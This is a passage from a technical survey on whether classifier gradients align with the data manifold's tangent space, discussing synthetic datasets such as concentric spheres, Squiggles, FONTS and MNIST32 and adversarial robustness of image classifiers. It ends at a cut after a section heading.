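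If the classes have separate manifolds A and B, the factors no longer cancel. Let the density of each class be uniform along its manifold and fall off as exp(−D²/2σ²), where D is the distance to that manifold. The log-ratio of B to A is then, up to a constant,

(D_A² − D_B²) / 2σ².

At a point x on A, D_A is at its minimum of zero, so it contributes nothing to the gradient. The remaining term's gradient is (p − x)/σ², where p is the point of B nearest to x, so the ideal gradient points directly toward the other class. On the inner sphere, p is 1.3x, so the gradient is 0.3x/σ², which is radial.

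Even when the classes lie on separate manifolds, the ideal gradient may not be perpendicular to the manifold, because the other class may lie in a tangent direction. Suppose the classes are two circles of radius 1, centred at (0, 0) and (4, 0). At the point (1, 0), the direction to the nearest point of the other circle is perpendicular to the first circle, so the fraction in tangent space is 0. At the point (0, 1), that direction is (4, −1)/√17 and the tangent direction is (1, 0), so the fraction is 0.97.

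A straight line halfway between these circles also separates them perfectly. The gradient of this classifier is (1, 0) everywhere, so the fraction varies from 0 to 1 around each circle. Its root mean square is √(1/2), which equals the random baseline. A classifier with perfect accuracy can therefore score 0 on concentric circles and match the random baseline on circles side by side. Interpreting a low fraction requires knowing how the classes are arranged as well as the baseline.

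### A curve on which half the gradients are perpendicular

If both classes lie on one connected manifold, a smooth score that is negative on one class and positive on the other must change somewhere along the manifold between them, so some tangent gradient is unavoidable. But Bordt and colleagues proved that this doesn't guarantee a tangent gradient at most of the data points.

Their manifold is a closed curve that follows the edges of a cube, or of a hypercube in higher dimensions. The first coordinate runs from −½ to ½ and the others from 0 to 1. In three dimensions the curve begins as follows:

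(−½, 0, 0) → (½, 0, 0) → (½, 1, 0) → (−½, 1, 0) → (−½, 1, 1).

Every other edge runs along the first coordinate. A detour then leads back to the start, with equal lengths along the first coordinate and perpendicular to it. The whole curve travels about 3.41 units along the first coordinate and the same distance perpendicular to it. Bordt and colleagues round the corners to make the curve smooth, but the rounded parts can be arbitrarily short.

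Each point's label is the sign of its first coordinate, x₁. Removing the points with |x₁| < ε, for a small ε, leaves a narrow gap between the classes wherever the curve crosses x₁ = 0. The remaining data are spread evenly along the curve.

The classifier is a two-layer ReLU network of unlimited width. For each data point, the score multiplied by the label (1 or −1) measures how correct the classifier is, and the margin is the smallest of these products. Larger weights alone could increase the margin, so Bordt and colleagues require each hidden unit's input weights, bias and output weight together to form a vector of length 1. They look for the network with the largest margin under this constraint.

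The proof concentrates on two points from opposite classes that lie just across a gap from each other, (ε, 0, 0) and (−ε, 0, 0). A hidden unit's output at these points depends only on its bias, its output weight and its weight on x₁. Any weight on another coordinate uses up part of the fixed length without helping to separate them, so the best units have none. Solving for the remaining weights gives a network with just two kinds of hidden unit. Up to a constant factor, its score is

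f(x) = max(0, x₁ + ε) − max(0, ε − x₁).

Bordt and colleagues check that no other data point has a smaller margin than these two, which completes the proof that the network is optimal. For x₁ ≥ ε the score is x₁ + ε, and for x₁ ≤ −ε it is x₁ − ε. The score has the correct sign on all the data, and its gradient is (1, 0, 0) at every data point.

This gradient is tangent to the curve on the stretches that run along the first coordinate, where the fraction is 1, and perpendicular on the others, where the fraction is 0. By the theorem, each case covers more than 49% of the data in any dimension above one. The average fraction is therefore about 0.5, although almost no individual point has that value. In 1,024 dimensions the random baseline for a curve would be 0.03, so reporting only the average would make the gradients look well aligned.

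Anders and colleagues had already produced off-manifold gradients by altering a model on purpose. Here, the gradients come from the solution with the largest margin. Earlier work by Lenaic Chizat and Francis Bach connects that solution to what training produces in very wide two-layer networks, and Bordt and colleagues conclude that ordinary training can produce off-manifold gradients. They also trained a two-layer network on the problem, but this simulation is much weaker evidence than the theorem, and they present it only as a plot, without stating the width or the dimension.

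The example complicates the idea that a gradient must be tangent to explain a prediction. The label depends only on x₁, and the gradient points along x₁ everywhere, so in one sense it is the correct explanation even where it is perpendicular to the curve. Projecting it onto the tangent space, as Anders and colleagues recommend, would leave a zero vector on half the data. That zero is also meaningful, because small moves along the curve don't change the score on those stretches. The perpendicular gradient is a fault if the goal is to find which realistic changes would affect the prediction, but not if the goal is to find which coordinate determines the label.

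### Circles and planes with unused dimensions

The number of off-manifold directions, d − k, is the codimension. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) varied it in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* while keeping the data the same. Their CIRCLES dataset has two concentric circles with radii 1 and 3, and 1,000 random training points on each. Any number of extra coordinates can be added, all set to zero. Their PLANES dataset has two parallel square sheets a distance of 2 apart, and can be extended in the same way. In both datasets, the ideal boundary is a distance of 1 from the data.

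Ordinary networks trained on CIRCLES became steadily less robust as the codimension grew. On PLANES, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained networks adversarially against perturbations of length up to 1, but shorter attacks still succeeded. The successful attacks could be even shorter at higher codimensions.

They also computed the single-step attack of length 1 for ordinary networks on CIRCLES and measured its angle to the space of off-manifold directions. This version of the attack limits the length of the perturbation rather than the change per coordinate, so it points along the gradient of the loss. An angle below 10° means the fraction in tangent space is below sin 10° ≈ 0.17. The table compares their results with the shares expected for random directions, calculated from the distribution of a single coordinate of a random unit vector.

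| Codimension | Attacks within 10° of perpendicular | Random directions within 10° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | nearly 100% |

At codimensions 1 and 10, the gradients are much closer to perpendicular than random directions would be. At 100 the difference is small, and at 500 it is reversed, with 7% of the gradients having a larger tangent part than almost any random direction would have. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell conclude that the attacks are well aligned with the off-manifold directions. This is true at every codimension, but at 100 and 500 it is weak evidence about the networks, because a random vector would also be well aligned.

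A perpendicular gradient on CIRCLES can also be useful or useless. One off-manifold direction, the radial one in the plane of the circles, separates the classes, and the ideal gradient points along it. The other off-manifold directions are the unused coordinates, which carry no information. A gradient along either kind has a fraction of 0, so neither the fraction nor the angle can distinguish a useful gradient from a useless one. There are 499 unused coordinates at codimension 500 but none at codimension 1, so the 88% at codimension 1 are close to the ideal direction.

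Sensitivity to the unused coordinates probably contributes to the loss of robustness. Without weight decay, the first-layer weights on those coordinates keep their random initial values, as they do with flat data. This holds for Adam too in this case, because the unused directions are coordinate axes, so the derivatives for those weights are exactly zero. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell saw robustness fall under both Adam and plain stochastic gradient descent.

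High codimension doesn't by itself make a classifier vulnerable. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training point, kept essentially perfect accuracy under these attacks at every codimension. Moving an input along an unused coordinate adds the same amount to its squared distance from every training point, so the closest point stays the same.

Adversarial training perturbs inputs in the unused directions, but only around the training points. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell give an upper bound on the fraction of the region within distance 1 of the sheets that also lies within distance 1 of a training point. For the sparsest grid of training points that leaves no gaps on the sheets, the bound is π/d, or about 0.6% in 500 dimensions. A network can generalise beyond the region it has seen, so this doesn't prove it will fail elsewhere. But the experiments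 are consistent with the calculation. Training on 6,498 points instead of 450 made the networks more robust, especially at low codimension, though never as robust as a nearest-neighbour classifier with 450 points.

### Curvature as an adjustable setting

Recent work has varied the geometry of synthetic manifolds to study generalisation, meaning performance on new data. *Learning Beyond Euclid* (2025) compares positively curved, negatively curved and flat data, each with three intrinsic dimensions in a 100-dimensional space, and reports the gap between training and test performance for a network with one hidden layer. *The Propagation Field* (2026) gives each class its own curved manifold, with adjustable curvature, noise, distance between class centres and overlap between the classes' subspaces. The paper uses these settings to make classification harder and to test networks on shifted data.

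In *Staying on the Manifold*, Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis (2025) add training noise that follows the manifold, for example by projecting ordinary noise onto the tangent space and then moving the point along the manifold. This improved generalisation on highly curved manifolds, and on simpler ones it did at least as well as training without noise. Noise of this kind should affect the fraction of the gradient in tangent space differently from ordinary noise. To first order, small tangent noise changes the output only through the on-manifold part of the gradient, so training with it should shrink that part and not affect the off-manifold part. Any change in the fraction should therefore be a decrease.

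### Do separated classes resemble real ones?

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, object to drawing conclusions about images from the concentric spheres. A point in 500 dimensions isn't a picture or a sound, so no change to it can be imperceptible in the usual sense, and people can't solve the task. They also object to placing the classes on separate manifolds, because real classes often meet. Even some handwritten digits could be either a 1 or a 7. If the manifolds never meet, the true boundary between the classes lies outside the data, and nobody can measure how close a data point is to being ambiguous.

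This limits what the spheres can show about errors. A distance of 0.18 between a point and an error is small compared with the spacing of the data, but the experiment can't show whether a person would find the error absurd or understandable. Kindermans and Staats built Squiggles, a set of drawn curves whose two classes do meet, to make that distinction.

The ideal gradient on the spheres is radial whether or not anyone can see the data, and this one example is enough to refute the claim that every good classifier has tangent gradients. The objection matters only for how common such cases are likely to be. If two classes of photographs blend gradually into each other on one shared manifold, the ideal gradient is tangent, as Bordt and colleagues argue, and the spheres are a poor guide. If a gap separates the classes, the ideal gradient points across it and may leave the manifold.

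The objection applies less to the hypercube curve, because its classes lie on one connected curve that the true boundary crosses, although the data stop just short of the boundary. Half of the gradients are still perpendicular to the curve. However, the curve is an artificial shape chosen to produce this result. *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (2026) argues more broadly that synthetic manifolds are too simple, while the geometry of real datasets is entirely hidden. It instead builds families of images by rotating, shifting and scaling them in small steps, and estimates curvature and other geometric quantities from the differences between neighbouring images.

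## Images drawn by a differentiable program

Pictures that a program draws from a short list of numbers mean something to people, unlike points on a sphere. If each step of the drawing is differentiable, the tangent space is still exact, and people can see how moving along each direction in it changes the picture.

Two datasets of this kind, Squiggles and FONTS, come from research on adversarial examples, so their published results are mostly about how often attacks succeed. These results are still relevant to the gradient. An attack on the latent code z follows the gradient of the loss with respect to z, which is Jᵀg by the chain rule. Jᵀ maps every off-manifold vector to zero, so this attack can use only the on-manifold part of g, while an attack on the pixels can use all of it.

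### From a list of numbers to a squiggle

Each Squiggles image shows one curve, and the task is to decide whether the curve crosses itself. Kindermans and Staats generate an image and its label in five steps.

1. Draw a latent code at random. In SineNet, the version they analyse most, it has 1,200 numbers: 300 horizontal amplitudes aᵢ, 300 vertical amplitudes bᵢ, 300 frequencies ωᵢ and 300 phases φᵢ.
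2. Compute 100 points on the curve Θ(t) = Σᵢ (aᵢ, bᵢ) sin(ωᵢt + φᵢ), at evenly spaced values of t from −2 to 2.
3. Join the points with straight lines and use a geometry library to check whether the path crosses itself. The answer is the label.
4. Rescale the points so that the longer side of the curve measures 0.8, and centre them in a square of side 1.
5. Divide the square into 60 by 60 pixels and give each pixel the brightness exp(−(60D)²), where D is its distance to the nearest of the 100 points.

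The brightness is 1 at a point of the curve, 0.37 one pixel width away and 0.02 two pixel widths away. The labelling step isn't differentiable, but this doesn't matter because the tangent space doesn't depend on the label. Every other step is differentiable except at isolated kinks, for example where a pixel is equally far from two points. Because the program computes the label, Kindermans and Staats can generate as many correctly labelled images as they like and relabel an image after any change to its code.

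The formula in step 5 gives even distant pixels a brightness slightly above zero, so a network could in principle learn from shading too faint for people to see. Kindermans and Staats calculated that 32-bit arithmetic rounds this brightness to exactly zero beyond about ten pixel widths.

### How many directions a squiggle can move in

The intrinsic dimension k is the rank of the Jacobian, which can be much smaller than the length of the code. Here the code affects the image only through the 100 points, which have 200 coordinates. The Jacobian is therefore the product of a 3,600 by 200 matrix and a 200 by 1,200 matrix, and the rank of a product can't exceed the rank of either factor. So k is at most 200, and the random baseline is at most √(200/3600) ≈ 0.24. Using the code length of 1,200 as k would give a baseline of 0.58, and a fraction of 0.4 would wrongly appear worse than chance.

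Step 4 lowers the limit by three, to 197 directions, because shifting the whole curve sideways or upwards, or enlarging it, doesn't change the final image.

A computer can probably detect far fewer directions. The frequencies come from a standard normal distribution, so the largest of the 300 is usually around 3. Between t = −2 and t = 2, a sine wave of that frequency or lower agrees with a polynomial of degree 20 to better than one part in ten million, which is about the precision of 32-bit arithmetic. Such a polynomial has 21 coefficients, so changes to the code can move the horizontal coordinates in at most 21 numerically distinguishable directions, and the same holds for the vertical coordinates. After step 4, about 39 directions remain, and the baseline drops to about 0.10.

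So even when the program is known exactly, k depends in practice on the cutoff below which a singular value counts as zero. Anyone who measures the fraction on SineNet has to choose this cutoff and should report it. The other version of the dataset, Taylor, mostly avoids this problem. Its curves are polynomials of degree 7 with a code of only 14 numbers, and the rescaling cancels one of them, so k is at most 13 and the baseline is at most 0.06.

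### Attacks on the pixels and attacks on the code

Kindermans and Staats trained a ResNet-34, a standard 34-layer convolutional network, on about 66 million SineNet images, showing it each image once. It classified 98.75% of new images correctly. The task is harder than this accuracy suggests, since the same network reached only 89.35% when they trained it repeatedly on about 33,000 images, and 97.95% when they used about two million.

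They then attacked the pixels with projected gradient descent. Perturbations of length 0.15 reduced accuracy from 98.75% to 12.86%. Spread over 3,600 pixels, a perturbation of this length changes a typical pixel by 0.0025 of the brightness range, which is very hard to see.

For attacks on the latent code, they tried nine perturbation sizes from 0.01875 to 4.8 and recomputed the true label each time. The most damaging size, 0.075, left accuracy at 94.8%. Larger attacks did less damage because they often changed the true label as well, or turned the curve into one that was easier to classify. Perturbation lengths in latent space and pixel space aren't comparable, but this hardly affects the conclusion, because none of the latent attacks did nearly as much damage as the pixel-space attacks.

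Accuracy under the best possible latent attack would be at most 94.8%. The attack used here pushes the network's prediction away from the original label, so it can end up crossing the true boundary, where the prediction should change. Searching directly for images where the network's prediction differs from the true label might find more errors.

The types of error also differ. To estimate how far an image is from the true boundary, Kindermans and Staats moved its code until the computed label changed. They chose the direction with a second network, trained on Taylor curves, to make it less likely that the two networks would share mistakes. About 6% of all images were within 0.01875 of the boundary, compared with 53% of the images the first network misclassified without any attack. In many of these misclassified images, the crossing is hard for people to spot too.

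Pixel attacks on the standard network worked almost regardless of an image's distance from the boundary, and the curves they affected often had an obvious crossing. Errors under the latent attack were closer to the boundary than typical images, but not as close as ordinary mistakes. Kindermans and Staats call errors near the boundary "excusable".

These results fit a network whose gradient is reliable along the manifold, where the two classes meet, and mostly arbitrary off it.

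### A meaningful direction can be off the manifold

Kindermans and Staats next trained a network on images with random noise of standard deviation σ = 0.08 added to every pixel. The noise has a typical length of 0.08 × 60 = 4.8, which is 32 times that of the pixel attack. They describe this as inflating the manifold like a balloon, because the region around each clean image now belongs to the training distribution. Accuracy under the pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%, and the remaining errors were about as close to the true boundary as ordinary mistakes.

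Training with noise also changed the attack directions. An attack on the standard network concentrated partly on relevant places in the drawing but also spread a checkerboard pattern over the image. An attack on the noise-trained network had no checkerboard and focused on a meaningful region. A viewer might assume from such a picture that the direction now lay along the manifold.

The generating program let them split the attack into parts on and off the manifold of clean drawings. They found that most of the attack's power came from the off-manifold part. They give no number, so it's unclear how much more than half this was.

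The geometry of a drawn line makes the result less surprising. If we ignore the pixel grid, the brightness s pixel widths to one side of a long straight stretch of the curve is exp(−s²). Moving the line slightly sideways changes the brightness in proportion to s·exp(−s²), which has opposite signs on the two sides. Fading the line changes it in proportion to −exp(−s²), which is the same on both sides. The products of these two changes cancel when summed over all s, so fading the line is perpendicular to moving it sideways.

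The program always draws lines with the same thickness and full brightness, so a faded line is off the manifold. But if one strand fades out where two strands cross, the crossing disappears, which any viewer would consider a meaningful change. People compare the picture with every drawing they can imagine, including ones with fainter lines, whereas the tangent space contains only the changes this program can make. Strokes in handwritten digits vary in thickness and darkness, so a similar change there could be largely on-manifold.

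So a gradient can look meaningful without lying mostly on the manifold, and inspecting pictures can't confirm the alignment hypothesis. But the experiment doesn't show that noise training fails to improve alignment. Even if the fraction of the gradient in tangent space were 0.6, far above the baseline, 64% of the effect of a small step along the gradient would come from its off-manifold component.

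### Larger drawings and photographs

Kindermans and Staats doubt that their defence would work as well on photographs. To test one reason for this doubt, they drew the same curves at 120 by 120 pixels, four times the original number. A perturbation must then be twice as long, 0.30 instead of 0.15, to change each pixel by the same typical amount, so the table compares the two resolutions at those lengths.

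| Image size | Standard network, no attack | Standard network, strongest latent attack | Noise-trained network, pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 by 60 | 98.75% | 94.8% | 92.84% |
| 120 by 120 | 99.59% | 98.62% | 88.52% |

The sharper drawings made the task easier and the network more reliable on the manifold, but less robust in pixel space. The curve still has 100 points, so the number of on-manifold directions is the same at both resolutions, while the number of off-manifold directions has roughly quadrupled. Kindermans and Staats note that the volume around the manifold grows exponentially, so a network may need much more data to behave properly throughout it. They don't expect noise training to scale indefinitely.

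A formula from Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, gives a rough idea of the difficulty. Suppose that a linear classifier gets an image wrong with probability μ when noise of standard deviation σ is added to the pixels. The distance from the clean image to the nearest error is then

−σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away. In the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images, a typical noisy image is 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far. Random noise thus rarely hits the errors that an attacker can reach with a tiny step.

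By the formula, a classifier on Squiggles with σ = 0.08 must have an error rate in noise below 3% to keep errors further away than 0.15. To keep them further away than 0.30, the rate must be below 0.009%, over 300 times lower. Neural networks aren't linear, but Ford and colleagues found that most of their test images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet came close to the linear prediction.

They also trained networks with noise on both photo collections. This increased the average distance to the nearest error, but on CIFAR-10 adversarial training increased it more. Kindermans and Staats acknowledge that the noise defence was much more effective on Squiggles than in these earlier experiments. Besides the number of pixels, they mention two other possible reasons, the amount of data and the quality of the labels. Squiggles was about 55 times the size of ImageNet, and many photographs have several acceptable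 labels. They predict that networks trained on a dataset like ImageNet, but with more images and cleaner labels, would still have adversarial examples, although noise training would help somewhat more than it does now.

Recent dimension estimates suggest that photographs are a harder case in this respect. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) puts the dimension of a set of natural images at about 20 with one estimator and 45 with another, in a space of 150,528 input coordinates. Those values are close to the 39 or so directions that a computer can detect in SineNet, but the photographs have 42 times as many coordinates. With the same change per coordinate, the perturbation would be 6.5 times as long as on the small squiggles. For σ = 0.08, the linear formula would then require an error rate in noise of around 10⁻³³. Larger noise would relax this requirement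 but also hide more of the photograph.

### Letters with six continuous parameters

FONTS, an earlier dataset of drawn images, comes from *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018). It contains 1.12 million images, made by applying 112 random transformations to a 28 by 28 pixel picture of each letter from A to J in each of 1,000 typefaces. Each transformation shifts, shears, scales and rotates the letter, with rotations of up to 90 degrees either way. For every pixel of the new image, the program finds the corresponding point in the original picture and interpolates the brightness there. This procedure, called a spatial transformer, is differentiable with respect to the transformation.

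The data files that Stutz and colleagues released store six continuous numbers for each image: two shifts, two shears, a scale and a rotation angle. The letter and typeface are chosen from a list and can't vary continuously, so they contribute nothing to the tangent space. The manifold therefore consists of 10,000 separate sheets, one for each combination of letter and typeface, and each sheet has at most six dimensions. With d = 784, the random baseline is at most √(6/784) ≈ 0.09.

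The Jacobian's rank can also fall below six here. To first order, rotating an untransformed letter is the same as applying its two shears by equal and opposite amounts, so the three corresponding columns of the Jacobian are linearly dependent and the rank is at most five. Randomly transformed letters almost never land exactly on such a point, but the sixth singular value is small near one.

### Adversarial examples that stay on the manifold

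Stutz and colleagues define an on-manifold adversarial example as a perturbed image that could still come from the data distribution, and that the classifier gets wrong even though the true label is the most probable one for that image. The condition on the label matters because moving along the manifold can change an image's class. On Squiggles, Kindermans and Staats enforce this condition by recomputing the label. On FONTS, holding the letter and typeface fixed is enough, since no permitted transformation changes which letter was drawn.

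To find such examples, Stutz and colleagues solve

max over ζ of L(f(dec(z + ζ)), y), with every entry of ζ between −0.3 and 0.3,

where dec is the drawing program, z holds the six transformation numbers, f is the classifier and y is the true letter. The result is the same letter, slightly turned, sheared, resized or shifted, which the classifier takes for another. These examples exist, but Stutz and colleagues found them considerably harder to obtain than ordinary ones.

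Stutz and colleagues used the same definition to question a claim by Tsipras and colleagues, who proved that no classifier can be both accurate and robust on a simple artificial dataset. In that proof, the attacker may shift a feature so far that the other class becomes more probable for the new input. Stutz and colleagues argue that changing the prediction is then correct, so the input isn't an adversarial example. They accept that other definitions lead to other conclusions.

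### How far ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold

For comparison, Stutz and colleagues attacked the pixels directly. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 of the brightness range, a far larger limit than on Squiggles, but it stopped as soon as the predicted letter changed. They then searched for the nearest image on the manifold by adjusting the six transformation numbers, with the letter and typeface fixed.

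The nearest image was almost always the original, so the distance to the manifold was about equal to the length of the perturbation. Stutz and colleagues conclude that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold in an almost perpendicular direction. They show the distances as a histogram and don't report an average.

This is less informative than it sounds, because a random perturbation also points almost entirely off the manifold. The same problem affects the angles that Khoury and Hadfield-Menell measured at high codimension. If a fraction q of a perturbation's length lies in the tangent space, its distance from the flat approximation of the manifold is √(1 − q²) times its length. That distance is 99.6% of the length for a random perturbation with q = 0.09, and still 95% for one with q = 0.3, over three times the baseline. Such distances can hardly distinguish a gradient that avoids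 the manifold's tangent directions from one that is unrelated to them or even moderately aligned with them. The fraction q would distinguish these cases, and the drawing program provides everything needed to compute it.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele's *Supplementary Material for Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* also contains the argument used for the concentric spheres. If a well-trained classifier has the same loss everywhere on the manifold near an image, the loss gradient has no on-manifold part. This doesn't explain why the off-manifold part should be large, because the whole gradient would vanish if the loss were exactly zero, its lowest possible value. One possible explanation is that training leaves some weights near their random starting values.

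### On-manifold errors and test error

An on-manifold adversarial example is an image the program could have drawn, so a classifier's mistake on it would also show up in a large enough test set. Stutz and colleagues therefore expected on-manifold robustness to improve with test accuracy. They trained five networks at each training set size, from 250 to 40,000 images, and attacked them all. Test error and the success rate of the on-manifold attack both fell as the training set grew, and the two were closely related.

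The success rate of ordinary pixel attacks barely changed with test error, except for adversarially trained networks. For a network without convolutions, the success rate stayed close to 100% however accurate the network was. Stutz and colleagues found the same pattern with other attacks and architectures, though it was less clear when they computed the perturbation on one network and applied it to another.

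The Squiggles results extend this relationship to much larger training sets. At 60 by 60 pixels, the network's error rate was 1.25% without an attack and 5.2% under the strongest latent attack. At 120 by 120 pixels, the rates were 0.41% and 1.38%. Training on millions of images made the network fairly robust to on-manifold attacks, but the pixel attack still succeeded almost every time.

If more data reduces sensitivity along the manifold but doesn't affect sensitivity off it, the fraction of the gradient in tangent space should fall as a standard classifier on FONTS improves. The success rates don't prove this, but one would expect it when the label is constant on every sheet.

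Stutz and colleagues also trained networks with on-manifold adversarial examples. On FONTS, this clearly improved test accuracy, especially with few training images. Adversarial training on pixels made the task harder and needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much data to match the accuracy of ordinary training.

FONTS also lets researchers compare the true manifold with a learned one. Stutz and colleagues trained a separate generative network for each letter and used it in place of the drawing program. The on-manifold examples were less clean. The boldness or details of a letter sometimes changed, and letters were occasionally misshapen, but training on these examples kept most of the benefit. The benefit disappeared when they used a single network for all letters. Small steps in its latent code could turn one letter into another, so some training images had the wrong label.

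### Rendered objects

Rendered scenes have the lighting, depth and background that flat drawings of letters and squiggles lack, and their generating factors are still known. For example, Zenke Lab's *TLT12* contains rendered videos of objects from 12 categories, in which one or more factors change smoothly while the others stay fixed. Every frame comes with a complete list of the factors that produced it. The dataset was made to evaluate self-supervised learning, which trains networks without labels, but it could also be used to measure gradients.

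Such a measurement wouldn't require a differentiable renderer. If two neighbouring frames differ in only one factor, the difference between them divided by the change in that factor approximates one column of the Jacobian. Approximating the full tangent space requires a small step in each factor from the same starting frame. The approximation is least reliable at object edges, where a pixel can jump from object to background in one step.

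## Digits generated by a fixed autoencoder

Bordt and colleagues measured the fraction of the gradient that lies in tangent space on MNIST32, a dataset of generated handwritten digits. Research on drawn images has mostly measured how often attacks succeed. The MNIST32 images come from a decoder trained on real digits instead of a drawing program. They look much like ordinary MNIST digits, and differentiating the decoder gives their tangent spaces exactly.

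### Building MNIST32

1. Train a variational autoencoder with 10 latent numbers on MNIST. Bordt and colleagues used a variant called β-TCVAE, whose training loss includes an extra penalty for statistical dependence between the latent numbers.
2. Pass the real digits through the autoencoder, and train a second network, the labeller, to recover the original labels from the reconstructed images. On test images, it agreed with the original labels 96% of the time.
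3. Draw ten independent numbers from a standard normal distribution and decode them into a grey image of 32 by 32 pixels.
4. Label the image with the digit to which the labeller gives the highest probability, p. Keep the image with probability p², and otherwise discard it.
5. Differentiate the decoder at the ten numbers to get the tangent space.

Repeating steps 3 to 5 produced 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images with k = 10 and d = 1024, so the random baseline is about 0.10. The published code for step 5 runs one backward pass per pixel, or 1,024 passes per image. Forward-mode differentiation would need only ten passes because it computes the Jacobian column by column.

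### What each step may distort

The labels are predictions from another network, the labeller. Some of the 4% disagreement in step 2 comes from the labeller's mistakes, and some may come from reconstructions that no longer show the original digit. This disagreement doesn't limit the accuracy of a classifier trained on MNIST32, because the labeller's predictions count as correct by definition. The classifier that Bordt and colleagues tested scored above 99%, so it reproduces almost all of the labeller's predictions. But it can't copy the labeller's off-manifold gradient, because it is trained only on the final labels of images on the manifold.

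Step 4 thins out ambiguous digits. An image with p = 0.99 is kept 98% of the time, one with p = 0.7 about half the time and one with p = 0.5 a quarter of the time. Discarding images doesn't change the ones that remain, so their tangent spaces are still correct. Unlike the concentric spheres, the digit classes meet, because the decoder is continuous and all the images it can produce form one connected set. But few examples remain near the borders between classes, so the data provide little information about how steeply the classifier's score should change there.

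The dimension may also be slightly smaller than ten, because penalties on the latent code sometimes leave a latent number with almost no effect on the image. If only seven of the ten had a visible effect, the baseline would be 0.08 instead of 0.10, which would make little difference to the results.

The most important limit is that ten numbers can't record every way in which people's handwritten digits differ, so a real digit can vary in directions that the decoder can't produce. The decoder's tangent spaces are therefore at best approximate for MNIST itself.

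*Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) uses a similar method to test autoencoders rather than gradients. Its "pseudo-MNIST" digits come from a generative adversarial network, in which a generator is trained against a second network that tries to tell its images from real ones. The paper claims only a known upper bound on the dimension, because the generator may not use all of its latent numbers. It also treats the visual similarity between the generated and real digits as some evidence that their dimensions are similar. This evidence is weak, since a generator can lose small variations without anyone noticing the loss in a page of samples.

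### Standard and robust gradients

The main classifier was a small network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. Bordt and colleagues trained the same architecture adversarially for comparison. The table adds the squared fraction, which is the on-manifold share of the squared length.

| Direction | Mean fraction in tangent space | Fraction squared |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | 0.10 | 1% |
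| Gradient of the standard model | 0.31 | 10% |
| Input × Gradient, standard model | 0.40 | 16% |
| Gradient of the adversarially trained model | 0.68 | 46% |

(Input × Gradient multiplies each entry of the gradient by the brightness of its pixel.)

Adversarial training more than doubled the mean fraction, to 0.68, but a gradient with that fraction still has 54% of its squared length off the manifold. The average on-manifold share of squared length is slightly higher than the remaining 46%, because the mean of the squares exceeds the square of the mean by the variance. If the robust model's fractions have a standard deviation of 0.1, the average share is 47%. It would exceed half only if the standard deviation were above 0.19.

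The ratio of on-manifold to off-manifold length rose from 0.33 in the standard model to 0.93 in the robust model. By the theorem of Srinivas and colleagues, off-manifold noise accounts for about 90% of the standard model's squared response to very small noise and about 54% of the robust model's. These fractions don't show whether adversarial training shortened the off-manifold part or lengthened the on-manifold part, but the results on flat data suggest the off-manifold part shrank.

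Bordt and colleagues used strong attacks in training. For each update, they chose a perturbation length of 1, 4 or 8 at random and ran 100 steps of projected gradient descent. A perturbation of length 8 spread evenly over 1,024 pixels changes each pixel by 0.25, a quarter of the range if brightness runs from 0 to 1. A weaker attack during training might well produce a fraction between 0.31 and 0.68.

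### Is 0.10 too easy to beat?

A standard gradient's fraction is three times the random baseline, but it could be that high without the gradient following the curved manifold. If all the digits lay in a flat 100-dimensional subspace, every tangent space would lie in it too, and a gradient pointing in a random direction within that subspace would have a fraction of about √(10/100) ≈ 0.32.

That is almost the measured value. 100 dimensions is also a plausible size, since Melamed and colleagues found that 86 principal components capture 90% of the variance of MNIST. A standard classifier could therefore reach 0.31 just by ignoring pixel patterns that no digit contains, such as fine static or bright corners.

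One could test this by projecting the gradient at one digit onto the tangent space at an unrelated digit. A fraction still near 0.31 would mean the gradient is aligned only with digits in general, while a drop towards 0.10 would mean it is aligned with the local shape of the manifold.

The same explanation works less well for the robust model. Its fraction of 0.68 would require a flat subspace of only about 22 dimensions, which is too small to contain most of the variation in handwritten digits.

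### The attribution methods

An attribution gives every pixel a number meant to indicate how much the pixel contributed to a prediction. The gradient g is the simplest attribution. Bordt and colleagues compared it with three others, all computed from gradients after training.

- **Input × Gradient** has the entry xᵢgᵢ(x) for pixel i, where xᵢ is the pixel's value.
- **Integrated Gradients** averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference image x₀, often a black one, to x. It then multiplies each entry by xᵢ − x₀ᵢ. The entries add up to f(x) − f(x₀), the difference between the scores of the two images.
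- **SmoothGrad** adds random noise to x many times and averages the gradients at the noisy copies.

Input × Gradient had the highest mean fraction on MNIST32, probably partly because of the black background. At pixels where every nearby digit is black, the tangent directions have entries of zero, so any gradient there is entirely off-manifold. Multiplying by the image deletes this part if black has the value 0. Deleting off-manifold components that make up 40% of the gradient's squared length would be enough to raise the fraction from 0.31 to 0.40.

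Multiplying a random direction by the image would produce a similar gain. The baseline of 0.10 is therefore too low for Input × Gradient, and for Integrated Gradients with a black reference image. If a quarter of the pixels were equally bright and all variation between digits occurred in those pixels, the right baseline would be √(10/256) ≈ 0.20. The rise from 0.31 to 0.40 thus reflects the images more than the classifier.

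Integrated Gradients follows a straight line through faded copies of the digit, which the decoder may be unable to produce. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) replaces the line with a path learned by a generative model, but doesn't claim the path stays on the true data manifold. Proving that would require a defined manifold, a test of whether an image belongs to it, and a proof that every point on the path passes the test.

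MNIST32 makes it easy to construct paths that stay on the manifold. The decoder G can produce every image on the path G(z₀ + t(z − z₀)), where t runs from 0 to 1. The path moves only in directions tangent to the manifold, so the change in the classifier's score along it depends only on the on-manifold part of the gradient.

### Why averaging gradients may not be enough

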